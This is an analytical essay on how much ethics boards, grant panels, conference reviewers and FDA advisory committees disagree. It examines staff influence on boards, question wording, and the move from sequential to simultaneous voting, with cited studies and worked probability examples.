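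Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it. The committees agreed on 96 percent of all papers because they flagged so few. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only about 0.11.

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to ask where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

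score = quality of the paper + generosity of the reviewer + the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Conference organisers can correct for generosity by comparing each reviewer's scores across papers. Of the variation that remains, half is personal opinion that other reviewers do not share. If those opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers would cut their variance to a third, and the average scores from two committees would have a correlation of

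1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The actual correlation was 0.55. This may be because the model counts anything a paper's reviewers share as quality, including views they picked up from one another. If so, adding members to a board reduces scatter by less than simple averaging predicts.

Grant panels provide direct evidence that reviewers pick up one another's views. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. An application's result appeared to depend more on which reviewer it went to than on the research it proposed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement in the same project before and after the panels met, using Krippendorff's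 alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works for scores. Before discussion, alpha across individual reviewers was 0.08, barely above chance. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so reviewers had come to agree with the rest of their own panel but not with other panels.

The reviewers also differed in how much a weakness mattered to them. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was consistent, but that they translated the number of weaknesses into a score differently. A similar difference may explain why boards in the herbal trial reached different verdicts even though their minutes were similar.

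The NIH study was a hard test of agreement because the NIH had eventually funded every application in it, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* points out. Reviewers who rank only good proposals will disagree more than reviewers who see the full range. But agreement is also modest when funders score ordinary batches of proposals. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the proposals rather than the reviewers.

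The main counterexample is the European Union's Marie Curie programme, which funds researchers' training and careers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among its reviewers. Later figures from the same programme, in *A retrospective analysis of the peer review*, suggest less agreement. Of 50,727 proposals, only a quarter received scores within 10 points of one another from all three reviewers, and on 12 percent no two reviewers came that close.

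The animal committees' decisions agreed less than those of any other group, even though these committees, like ethics boards, had no quota. We might expect boards without a quota to agree more often, because they can approve everything that meets their standard. Funders and conferences have a limited number of places, so they must choose between similar proposals.

### Choosing among boards

When boards disagree, an applicant who can choose the board has an advantage. An American company can pick among the independent boards, and GAO's fake device needed only one approval. In England, Gale and colleagues advise researchers who think a refusal unjustified to apply to another board with a fuller defence, which HRA guidance allows. Opt-out consent did eventually go ahead in *The WHEAT pilot trial*, which ran in 11 English neonatal units, according to *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent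 process*.

Three of the 12 WHEAT boards (25 percent) refused, though with so few boards the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. If each board independently had a 25 percent chance of refusing, a researcher who tried three boards would be refused by all of them only 1.6 percent of the time (0.25³).

That is about right for one borderline proposal and boards picked at random. For proposals in general it is much too low, because some are bad enough that most boards would refuse them. A refusal from one board is therefore a sign that the next will refuse as well. If boards refuse a share p of proposals and their agreement has a given kappa, then

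P(second board refuses | first board refused) = p + κ(1 − p)

If each board approves a quarter of proposals (p = 0.25) and kappa is one third, close to what NeurIPS found, the chance that a second board approves a proposal the first approved is 0.25 + 0.25 = 50 percent, twice what it would be if the boards decided independently. Reviewers seem to agree more about weak proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the poorer applications 81 to 82 percent of the time, but agreed on the best ones only 33 to 35 percent of the time. Part of that gap arises because a much wider range of scores counted as unfundable.

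An invented example shows who benefits from a choice of boards. Of 1,000 proposals, 200 are seriously flawed and 800 are sound. Every board refuses 75 percent of the flawed proposals and 12.5 percent of the sound ones, so each refuses 25 percent overall, and the kappa between boards is one third.

| Rule | Flawed proposals approved (of 200) | Sound proposals refused (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| One board decides | 50 | 100 |
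| Researcher may try up to three boards | about 116 | about 2 |
| Two boards must both approve | about 13 | about 188 |

If researchers may try three boards, all three refuse 8.6 percent of proposals, over five times the 1.6 percent we would expect if the boards decided independently. Even so, more than half of the flawed proposals get through, compared with a quarter when one board decides. Nearly every sound proposal gets through too, so a right to try again does remedy false refusals. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm the flawed proposals do. In its 2021 experiment, NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee wanted, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. This let in 92 extra papers without hurting anyone.

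The example assumes that researchers don't know which boards are lenient and send the same proposal each time. A researcher who does know needs only one attempt. One who fixes the problems that the first board found has a better chance at the second because the proposal has improved. The risk of approving a flawed proposal is greatest when the second board doesn't know about the first refusal, because it then has to find the flaw itself.

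### Remedies

The HRA has tried giving boards templates for their reviews and minutes, which divide the ethical issues into ten areas, such as consent and the balance of risk and benefit. The boards in both exercises had these templates and still disagreed widely. They often recorded no issues under a heading, then gave issues of that kind as reasons for their decision. Without similar exercises from before the templates, we cannot tell whether the templates helped.

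There is also little evidence for training. The HRA uses the results of its exercises to plan training, and Trace and Kolstoe suggest extra help for boards that are outliers, but a board may be an outlier on their score because it reads more thoroughly than the rest. Among grant reviewers, more expertise did not bring more agreement about which applications to fund. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined possible predictors of agreement, including reviewers' experience and expertise, in 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, and most of the effects were small. The study didn't train any reviewers, so it can't rule out that a good training course would do more.

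Gale and colleagues want the HRA to create a searchable record of past decisions, which looks more promising for disputes about principle. The boards that refused WHEAT disagreed with the others about whether opt-out consent was acceptable, and a published ruling could settle that sort of question for every board. A precedent would help much less when one board notices an error that another misses. That problem calls for more readers, or for readers who work separately before comparing their findings.

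Letting researchers reply to objections may do as much as any of these. In the WHEAT trial, nine boards first made different demands, but all reached the same verdict after the researchers sent them the same written replies. But these researchers were experienced, well prepared and determined to defend their design, and a board may be wrong to give way to a persuasive applicant.

The most popular remedy is to have one board approve a study for all its sites. This prevents one hospital's board from demanding a change that another's forbids, but it doesn't make boards any more consistent with each other. Gale and colleagues point out that Britain's single-approval system largely hides the inconsistency. A single board's false refusal also stops the study at every site instead of just one, and its false approval exposes participants at every site. An organisation that adopts a single board could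 keep checking consistency by sending a random sample of cases to a second one. NeurIPS did this with a tenth of its papers, which added about a tenth to the reviewers' workload.

Some disagreement may be worth keeping. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, points out that some disagreement is desirable because reviewers have different expertise. Cortes and Lawrence add that it may be better for reviewers to make different mistakes, because if they all make the same ones, the same kind of paper will lose out every time. Trace and Kolstoe think some inconsistency between ethics boards is inevitable, and that nobody has yet worked out how much is acceptable.

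The case for letting boards differ is stronger for funders than for boards that protect people. If funding panels have different tastes, a scientist with an odd but brilliant idea may find one that backs it. But differences between boards also give a dangerous proposal more chances of approval, and the people it would endanger have no say in which board the researcher picks.

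## Which cases reach the board, and what staff tell it

Most ethics applications never reach a full board. At an American university, the researcher usually proposes a category of review on the application form, and the ethics office's staff confirm or change it. If the staff agree that a study is exempt, it can begin without any board member reading it. Staff also prepare the remaining cases for the meeting, so they influence how board members understand a case as well as whether it reaches them.

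### How many cases the full board sees

The share of applications that go to the full board depends mostly on the kind of research. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), 67 percent were exempt, 23 percent got expedited review and 3 percent went to the full board, according to UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The share was smaller at the University of Michigan (2024), where the board for health and behavioural sciences approved about 3,400 new submissions over two years, and only about 20 of them had gone to the full committee.

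Full review is much more common in medical research, which is more likely to carry more than minimal risk. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research (NACR)* covers 848 studies that closed at Northwestern University in 2010 and 2011. Half had first gone before a convened panel.

*Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews* describes a middle route in Britain called proportionate review. Staff or members use a screening tool to check that a study raises no material ethical issues, and three experienced members then review it remotely. Drug trials and research on prisoners or on adults who can't consent are not eligible. The study skips the full board but three people still review it, whereas an American exemption may mean that nobody does.

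### Sorting errors

When staff sort cases, they can mistakenly send the board one it didn't need to see, which wastes time, or keep back one it should have stopped, which is more dangerous. On the first mistake, *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* argues that the exempt category would suit the vast majority of social and behavioural studies but that institutions underuse it. Nobody seems to have measured how often staff make the second.

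The best indirect evidence comes from American veterans' hospitals, which audit their research every year. New federal rules widened the exempt category in January 2019. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, found that the exempt share of active studies rose from 6.1 percent in 2016 to 21.9 percent in 2024. If staff had been exempting dangerous studies, we might expect more harms. Auditors counted 15 serious, unexpected harms related to research in 3,801 studies in 2016, and 25 in 3,201 studies in 2024. The rate roughly doubled, but it varied so much from year to year that Tsan found no significant trend. With so few harms, the audits could easily have missed a real increase.

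Tsan nevertheless concludes that the new rules weakened protection, largely because missing consent forms rose from 0.03 to 0.12 percent of those audited. This conclusion seems too strong, because the rate had already reached about 0.1 percent in 2018, before the rules changed, and there was no comparison group. The missing forms also came from studies that still required consent, so they are weak evidence of whether staff were right to exempt other studies.

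In about 31,000 checks over nine years, the same audits found only one non-exempt study that had gone ahead without a board's approval. This suggests that researchers rarely avoid review altogether. It is weaker evidence that studies are correctly sorted into exempt and non-exempt, because an auditor who accepts an exempt label at face value will miss a study that was wrongly labeled.

Sorting errors matter because they put a ceiling on what the board can achieve:

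share of harmful proposals stopped = share that staff refer × share of those that the board stops

The hypothetical board described earlier stopped 80 percent of harmful proposals. If staff refer 90 percent of the harmful proposals to it, the system stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent. If they refer half, even a perfect board can stop only half, which is less than the 80 percent the original board would stop if it read every proposal.

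An institution could estimate its error rate by sending the board a random sample of the cases that staff had kept from it. This would work well for common mistakes but badly for rare ones. If 10 of 10,000 such cases are harmful proposals, a random sample of 500 will contain none of them about 60 percent of the time. Sampling heavily from the cases that staff found hard to classify would be more efficient.

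### Which drugs go to a committee

FDA staff choose most of the cases that go to its advisory committees. *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees* (Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie, 2017) explains that the first few drugs of a new class typically go to a committee and that later, similar drugs usually don't. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, according to a finding cited in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023).

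The remaining cases are not a random selection. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Advisory Committees As The Court Of Appeals* observed that in 2022 the committees seemed to serve mainly as a company's last chance to prevent or overturn a rejection. A committee that sees only drugs the staff already doubt will disagree with the staff more often than one that sees every drug, even if both committees judge drugs the same way. How often a board agrees with its staff therefore depends on who picked the cases.

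### The briefing papers

Once a case is on the agenda, staff write the summary, choose which results come first and which go in an appendix, and word the question. On many boards they also suggest an answer. FDA committee members have some protection against a one-sided file, because the company and the agency's reviewers normally write separate briefing papers.

The FDA's cancer division has moved away from this arrangement. Its head, Richard Pazdur, wanted the standard for his committee to be a single document written jointly with the company, according to Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint*. Caleb Alexander, a former member of the committee on nervous system drugs, called joint documents risky. He gave the example of aducanumab (Aduhelm), an Alzheimer's drug whose joint document was largely favourable although an FDA statistician dissented.

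Members voted almost unanimously against aducanumab even though the material they read largely favored it, so they did not simply absorb what they were told. The FDA approved the drug anyway. Alexander's worry still seems reasonable, because these members had the statistician's dissent in front of them. Members would find it much harder to spot the problems in a joint document that left out such a dissent.

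### The wording of the question

FDA guidance from 2008 says that voting questions should have few qualifiers and avoid leading wording and double negatives. It doesn't require staff to ask whether the FDA should approve the drug, and they often don't. Gulfo and colleagues examined the questions at 144 committee meetings on drugs and biological products between January 2011 and August 2016.

| How the question treated approval | Example, paraphrased | Share of meetings |
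|---|---|---|
| Directly | Should the FDA approve this painkiller for the proposed use? | 20% |
| Only indirectly | Do the drug's benefits and risks support approval? | 46% |
| Not at all | Did two trials show a meaningful benefit to patients? | 34% |

The wording varied widely between the FDA's divisions. The division for heart and kidney drugs asked directly about approval at every meeting, while the cancer division did so at only 1 of its 25. In 2010 the agency's device centre stopped asking its panels about approval and had them vote on safety, effectiveness and the balance of benefit and risk instead. It said this let members stick to their scientific expertise rather than rule on regulatory matters. Gulfo and colleagues object that panels had always discussed the science at length, so the change mainly removed a clear recommendation.

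The choice of question can reverse the result. In 1998 a committee considered Synercid, an antibiotic, for four uses. For infections with a bacterium resistant to vancomycin, a standard antibiotic, members voted 7 to 3 that the company had not demonstrated safety and effectiveness. The same ten members then voted 9 to 1 to recommend approval for that use. The two votes may be consistent, because patients with a resistant infection may have few other options, and a doctor can reasonably want a drug for them even if the evidence is weak. But if staff had asked only the first question, the committee would have appeared to oppose approval for that use.

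Members sometimes notice the problem. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) examines the explanations that members of the cancer committee gave for 990 votes between 2008 and 2022. Members described 92 of these votes as difficult, and in 7 of those 92 they blamed the wording. One member wanted the FDA to approve the drug but hated having to say whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Members reported difficulty in about 4 percent of votes on whether to approve a drug and about 9 percent of votes on its risks and benefits. More than half of the votes were on risks and benefits, and only 13.5 percent were directly on approval.

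These are low rates, and Greenberg and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no voting usually captures what members think. But members report difficulty only when they notice it. A member who answers a narrow question comfortably may not realise that a broader one would have led to a different recommendation.

Staff can also build a default into the question. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, the FDA asked whether it should delay approval until the results of a trial came in. This makes waiting the proposal, so a member who wants patients to have the drug now must vote no. Daval and colleagues found that wording varied substantially even between questions about the same kind of decision, but left its effect on votes to future research. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment, giving a group of experts the same file but half of them one wording and half the other.

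### Whether FDA committees follow the reviewers

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) gives the most direct measurement of the link between staff opinion and votes. The paper is mainly about whether members copy one another, but its data also include the FDA reviewer's assessment, scored as negative, neutral or positive. The data cover 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014.

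The share of members voting yes was 14.4 percentage points lower after a negative review than after a neutral one, and 18.3 points higher after a positive one. The gap between negative and positive reviews was about 33 points.

This association is strong, but members do not simply follow the reviewer. Together with dozens of other facts about the question and the member, the reviewer's score explained only about 8 percent of the variation in votes. The 33 points probably overstate the reviewers' influence, because reviewers and members look at the same trials, and a bad trial will make both less favorable. Newham and Midjord controlled for the type of question, the committee and whether the drug had priority review, but not for how good the evidence was.

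In June 2026, an FDA advisory committee clearly disagreed with agency staff about Moderna's flu vaccine. The FDA had refused to review the vaccine earlier in the year, then reversed that decision. Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, reported that agency scientists were sceptical of the evidence for the vaccine's benefits. Two days later the committee voted 9 to 0 that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 50 to 64, as Alvarado (2026) reported in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. It was also unanimous in favour for people aged 65 and over. One member called the results very robust, and another found them very convincing.

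The Moderna and aducanumab votes show that committees don't always ratify what staff put in front of them, but they don't show how often members defer in less prominent cases. Both meetings were closely watched and the staff criticisms were public, so members had good reason to read the evidence for themselves. A board that works through a long agenda in private may rely on its staff much more.

Members also learn from staff during the meeting. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to build a statistical model of how committees reach a decision. They estimate that cutting the time for questioning the FDA's specialists and the company would generally make recommendations much less accurate, which suggests that live questioning gives members something the papers do not. But the model assumes that all new information comes from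 the presenters' answers and that members have no private knowledge, so it can't be used to distinguish members whom staff rightly persuaded from those who simply deferred.

### Staff forecasts at the Federal Reserve

Whether deference is a bad thing depends on who is more often right, and interest-rate committees offer a rare chance to check. Economists at the US Federal Reserve prepare forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment. The policymakers see them and then publish forecasts of their own. A year or so later, everyone knows what happened. Researchers can then estimate

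outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × policymakers' forecast + error

If policymakers add useful information, c should be clearly above zero. Christina and David Romer tested this in *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008) (the FOMC is the committee that sets American interest rates). They found that someone who already had the staff forecast gained nothing from the policymakers' changes, which if anything made the forecast worse. On this evidence, the policymakers would have done better to defer to the staff.

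Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed that her work was a first pass on a limited amount of data. But Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that in more recent years policymakers had improved on the staff forecasts, especially when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. One plausible reading is that staff are hard to beat on routine questions, and that experienced outsiders add most when the usual methods stop working. If that holds for other boards, it is an argument for sending them the unusual cases.

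### Three reasons a board may agree with its staff

Suppose a town planning board follows its professional planners' recommendations nine times out of ten. Critics may call it a rubber stamp, but high agreement can have two other causes.

First, the planners and the board may both be good at judging cases. If each is right about 90 percent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in 81 percent of cases and both wrong in 1 percent, so they will agree in 82 percent even if the board never looks at the planners' recommendation.

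Second, weak proposals may be withdrawn before the vote. Suppose planners would recommend approving 80 projects out of 100. The board would accept all 80 and overrule the planners on half of the other 20, so it would agree with them 90 percent of the time. But if developers hear about the bad reviews in advance and withdraw 16 of those 20 projects, the board sees 84 projects and overrules the planners on only 2. Agreement rises to 98 percent, even though the board is just as independent as before.

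Something like this happens at the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 government applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told senators that these figures included only final applications. The government normally submits a draft about a week before the final application. One of the court's staff lawyers reads it, asks the government for more information and writes an analysis for the judge. If the judge seems unlikely to approve the application, the government can revise or drop it before filing. Walton reported that over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of applications.

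The court decided for itself which changes counted as substantive, but the figure still shows that a court can give applications a good deal of scrutiny and approve more than 99 percent of them. It doesn't show that the scrutiny was good enough. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. Its lawyers could question what the FBI had written but couldn't easily find out what it had left out.

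### How to test for deference

An experiment could separate deference from the other two explanations. Researchers would prepare two versions of each file, identical except that staff recommend approval in one and refusal in the other, and assign them to boards at random. Then

deference = P(approve | staff recommend approval) − P(approve | staff recommend refusal)

The evidence is the same in both versions and nobody can withdraw a case, so any difference must come from the recommendation. If deference accounted for the whole 33-point gap that Newham and Midjord observed, about 40 decisions on each version would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A 10-point effect would need about 400 on each version for the same chance.

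It would be wrong to attach a false recommendation to a live case where a bad decision could hurt someone, but researchers could use closed cases. They could also have members vote privately after reading the application and a neutral summary, then vote again after seeing the staff's recommendation. This method is safe for live cases and could be part of ordinary procedure. It may understate how much members defer to staff, because people who have just voted may be reluctant to change their minds.

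No published experiment appears to have tried either method on a review board and its own staff. In the closest one, 277 medical school researchers scored applications for awards, then saw randomly generated scores presented as those of other reviewers. They changed their own score in 47 percent of cases. Those scores supposedly came from equals, though, and board members might give more weight to staff who have spent weeks on a file, or less to staff they regard as subordinates. The FDA's switch to simultaneous voting in 2007 also didn't test the staff's influence, because it hid members' votes from one another but they had all still read the staff's papers.

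Neither method would show how many weak cases never reach the board. To count them, a board needs a log of every draft that records what staff asked the applicant to change and what happened next. The board could also use the log to check whether staff were turning away proposals it would have approved.

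## How members deliberate and vote

A board has several members partly because people with different training notice different things, and partly because a majority can be right more often than any single member. How much a board gains from having several members depends on how independent their judgements are. The FDA's committees are the best place to study this because they changed how they vote in 2007.

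### Independent judgements and shared errors

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the advantage of a majority in 1785. Suppose nine members vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), summed over k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

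Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. A majority of three such members would be right 78 percent of the time, and accuracy approaches 100 percent as the board grows. The theorem also implies that adding members lowers accuracy on questions that mislead most experts. For example, if each member is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right 27 percent of the time.

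Members' mistakes are usually related, because they read the same file and often had the same training. If all nine members rely on the same faulty evidence and draw the same conclusion from it, the gain from majority voting disappears, and the board is right 70 percent of the time, the same as each member.

Even a partly shared error limits how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose that in a fifth of cases the file leads every member to the wrong answer, and that in the rest each member is independently right 87.5 percent of the time. Each member is still right 70 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but the majority of nine is now right just under 80 percent of the time. Adding members cannot raise that above 80 percent unless they have different information.

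A voting rule can't correct a misleading file. But it can affect whether members make matters worse by copying one another.

### From voting in turn to voting at once

Until mid-2007, the chair of an FDA advisory committee called on members one by one, and each announced a vote, often with a comment. Since then, members have voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes aloud only after the count. The votes are still public, and Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*, found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a secret ballot.

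The FDA worried about what it called "momentum", meaning that members who voted late might follow a run of identical votes, perhaps without realising it. Critics at the time thought the committees were too friendly to drug companies, partly because of members' financial ties, and the many unanimous votes had made them more suspicious.

A simple example shows how momentum can mislead even sensible people. Suppose each of nine members is right 80 percent of the time, yes and no are equally likely at the start, and the first two members vote yes. The third privately leans towards no. But she has two yes opinions to set against her own, so the odds in favour of yes are

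(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 4 to 1

and she votes yes. Her vote tells the fourth member nothing, because she would have voted yes whatever she thought, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. The committee votes nine to nothing, but the result contains only two people's judgement. If all members reasoned like this, the committee would be wrong about 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent if they all voted at once.

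### How many votes followed the herd

Real members don't all reason like this, and Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to estimate how many do. In the model, each question has a right answer, and each member forms a private impression of it that may be mistaken. Some members vote on that impression alone. Others, called herd types, also consider the votes already cast. A herd vote is one that would have gone the other way if the member had ignored the earlier votes.

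Members may also agree because the evidence is clear, which makes herding hard to measure. The votes since 2007 show how much members agree when they can't see one another's votes. The order of yes and no votes before 2007 then shows how much extra agreement built up as members voted in turn.

Newham and Midjord estimate that around half of panelists were willing to vote against their own view if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that this happened in only 9 percent of the votes cast in turn. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes usually agreed with what the member already thought. They estimate that 55 percent of temporary members, who join for a particular meeting, were willing to follow earlier votes in this way, compared with 38 percent of regular members.

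On a committee of eleven, 9 percent is about one vote per question, which is often enough to make a split result unanimous. When Newham and Midjord simulated questions on which yes was the likely answer from the start, 43 percent of results were unanimous when members voted in turn and 28 percent when they voted at the same time. In their real data, the unanimous share fell from 48 percent with voting in turn to 29 percent with simultaneous voting.

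Herds can also form around the right answer, which does no harm. Newham and Midjord find that voting simultaneously is more accurate than voting in turn because it prevents the rare herds that form around a wrong answer. The difference is largest when each member's information is poor.

This comparison of accuracy comes from the model, not from what happened to the drugs. In the model, a member's private impression has about a 20 percent chance of being wrong. That estimate is based largely on how much members agree, so it can't account for mistakes they all share.

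### What happened to the drugs

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou in *Management Science*, looked at what happened to the drugs. It covers 563 committee meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016, at which members voted on 1,091 questions. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 percent before the change to 26 percent after it. When Chan and Markou adjusted for differences in the products, questions and membership, the fall was smaller, from 45 to 32 percent.

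They also measured how wide-ranging the discussions were. Software placed each word in an abstract space where words with similar meanings lie close together, and they calculated how widely the words from each meeting were spread. The spread increased after 2007, by about 3 percent on average in each of the space's 100 dimensions, though it's unclear whether anyone in the room would have noticed. The share of questions that named another member also rose, from 8.0 to 9.9 percent, and talking time became more equal.

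Chan and Markou judged the recommendations by following the 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had then approved. They counted a recommendation as a mistake if the drug later left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective. They also counted it as a mistake if the FDA later added or strengthened a boxed warning, its most serious safety warning.

| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
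|---|---|---|
| Committee recommended the drug | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| FDA approved a recommended drug | 70 of 78 (90%) | 145 of 155 (94%) |
| Drug later left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning later got one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| FDA later strengthened a boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

A committee can avoid bad recommendations simply by recommending fewer drugs. These committees recommended a slightly larger share than before, so greater caution doesn't explain the improvement. The figures can't show whether they also wrongly rejected fewer drugs.

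In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan says that decisions made by simultaneous voting are "more than twice as effective". The figures don't support so strong a claim, because only 11 drugs left the market in all. If three of the six from the earlier period had stayed on sale, the rates for the two periods would have been 4.3 and 3.4 percent, an unremarkable difference.

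The earlier drugs had also been on sale for longer, which left more time for safety problems to emerge. When Chan and Markou adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. They still estimated fewer withdrawals with simultaneous voting, and fewer strengthened warnings with sequential voting, but both estimates were too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

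The large fall in new boxed warnings may not be due to the committees, since the FDA decides which drugs carry one. The share of approved drugs that had a boxed warning from the start rose from 39 percent in the earlier period to 53 percent in the later one. The committees may have become better at spotting dangers in time, or the FDA may have begun to demand warnings earlier, whatever its committees said, after the scandal over Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004.

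Every committee came under the new rule at the same time, so there was no control group to help decide between these explanations. The FDA also tightened its rules on members' conflicts of interest around then. Chan and Markou still found their main results when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings under the same chair. These checks make a slow drift in committee membership a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out the effects of other changes at the FDA in 2007.

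Voting simultaneously probably makes members' votes more independent, and it may make recommendations safer. Since it takes almost no effort, a board doesn't need strong evidence to adopt it.

### Why unanimity fell

Researchers disagree about why so many votes were unanimous before 2007. The FDA blamed herding, and Newham and Midjord's estimates support that explanation. Chan and Markou think poorer discussion mattered at least as much. Members who expect to hear their colleagues vote and give reasons before their own turn have less need to question them beforehand than members who must all vote at once.

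In Chan and Markou's analysis, broader discussion accounts for 52.5 percent of the fall in unanimity. The remainder, which would include any herding, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence against herding, because the remainder's margin of error is wide enough to include the entire fall. Drugs that are hard to judge may produce both wide-ranging discussions and split votes, in which case the discussion may not have caused the disagreement.

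Newham and Midjord's model has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out discussion. But it relies on the order in which members voted, and a poor discussion should affect the first voter as much as the last. Both explanations are probably partly right.

Urfalino and Costa offer a third explanation, based on transcripts of 38 votes from the two and a half years before the change. They argue that the main problem was that members talked while voting. A member could say "yes, but only for children", which answers a different question, and the chair would count it as a yes.

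How members with conditional views voted sometimes affected the result. In 2005 a joint committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, but four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as a lower dose. Without those four, the vote would have been 13 to 15. In 2006 another committee voted on whether the available data showed that the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis. Seven members voted yes, eight voted no and one abstained. Four of the seven had said yes only for short-term use. Another member asked whether he could vote yes for the short term and no for the long term. The chair told him to choose, and he voted no.

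Talking while voting also reopened the debate. Urfalino and Costa found five meetings before the change at which members switched votes partway through. At one, the committee voted again and ten members switched. At the other four, the switches followed comments that colleagues added to their votes, or further discussion. Urfalino and Costa conclude that members were responding to arguments and not to the tally. But their method can only detect members who switched openly. Someone who planned to vote no, heard six people say yes and then said yes would look like any other yes voter in the transcript.

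Their count of votes also suggests that the change was smaller than the fall in unanimity implies. In the six committees they studied, unanimous votes fell from 45 to 36 percent, but other votes with a majority of at least 75 percent rose from 24 to 35 percent. Lopsided votes were therefore about as common as before, but more of them included a dissenter or two. Abstentions rose from 0.5 to 4.1 percent of individual votes, perhaps because members who would once have said "yes, but" now had no other way to express their doubts.

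All three explanations support the same procedure. Members should agree on what the question means, share their reasons as fully as they can, vote at the same time, and explain their votes afterwards. In Urfalino and Costa's terms, they should share reasons but reach judgements separately.

Some people have questioned whether advisory committees need to vote at all. *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, had suggested that votes were useful but not necessary at every meeting. Of the 30 current and former members the federation interviewed in 2024, 87 percent gave voting the highest score for importance. We might expect members to value their own votes, but a vote also records exactly how many people disagreed, which a summary of the discussion can easily obscure.

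### Seats and speaking order

Members who vote simultaneously can still influence one another earlier in the meeting, when they speak in turn. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee studied split votes from 1997 to 2005 on the panel that reviews heart devices. Where members sat determined when they spoke, and those who spoke later were significantly more likely to end up in the minority.

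This is not what simple herding predicts, since members who copy earlier votes should end up in the minority less often. A more likely explanation is that the first speakers shape how everyone else sees the case, so their view tends to become the majority's. The pattern also appeared at meetings where members voted at once, so the 2007 rule would not have removed it. (Those meetings also suggest that not every panel voted in turn before 2007, as Chan and Markou's comparison assumes. If so, their comparison may understate the effect of the change.)

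The result comes from a single panel, and it would mean little if, for example, the more senior members always came early in the order. Newham and Midjord checked for this in the drug committees and found that the order was unrelated to members' education or to whether they were regular or temporary members.

The European Parliament offers a cleaner test of whether seating affects votes, because it usually seats members of the same party alphabetically. Chicago Booth reports that two members of the same party were 13 percent less likely to vote differently if they sat side by side. The effect persisted when they sat apart in the parliament's other chamber, which suggests that they had influenced each other's views and weren't just copying a neighbour's raised hand.

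In MIT News' *New paper examines how seating of FDA advisory committee members might impact their votes*, Broniatowski argues that committees can't eliminate this kind of influence and should learn to use it. A chair could at least change who speaks first from one case to the next, so that the same person doesn't always have the first speaker's extra influence.

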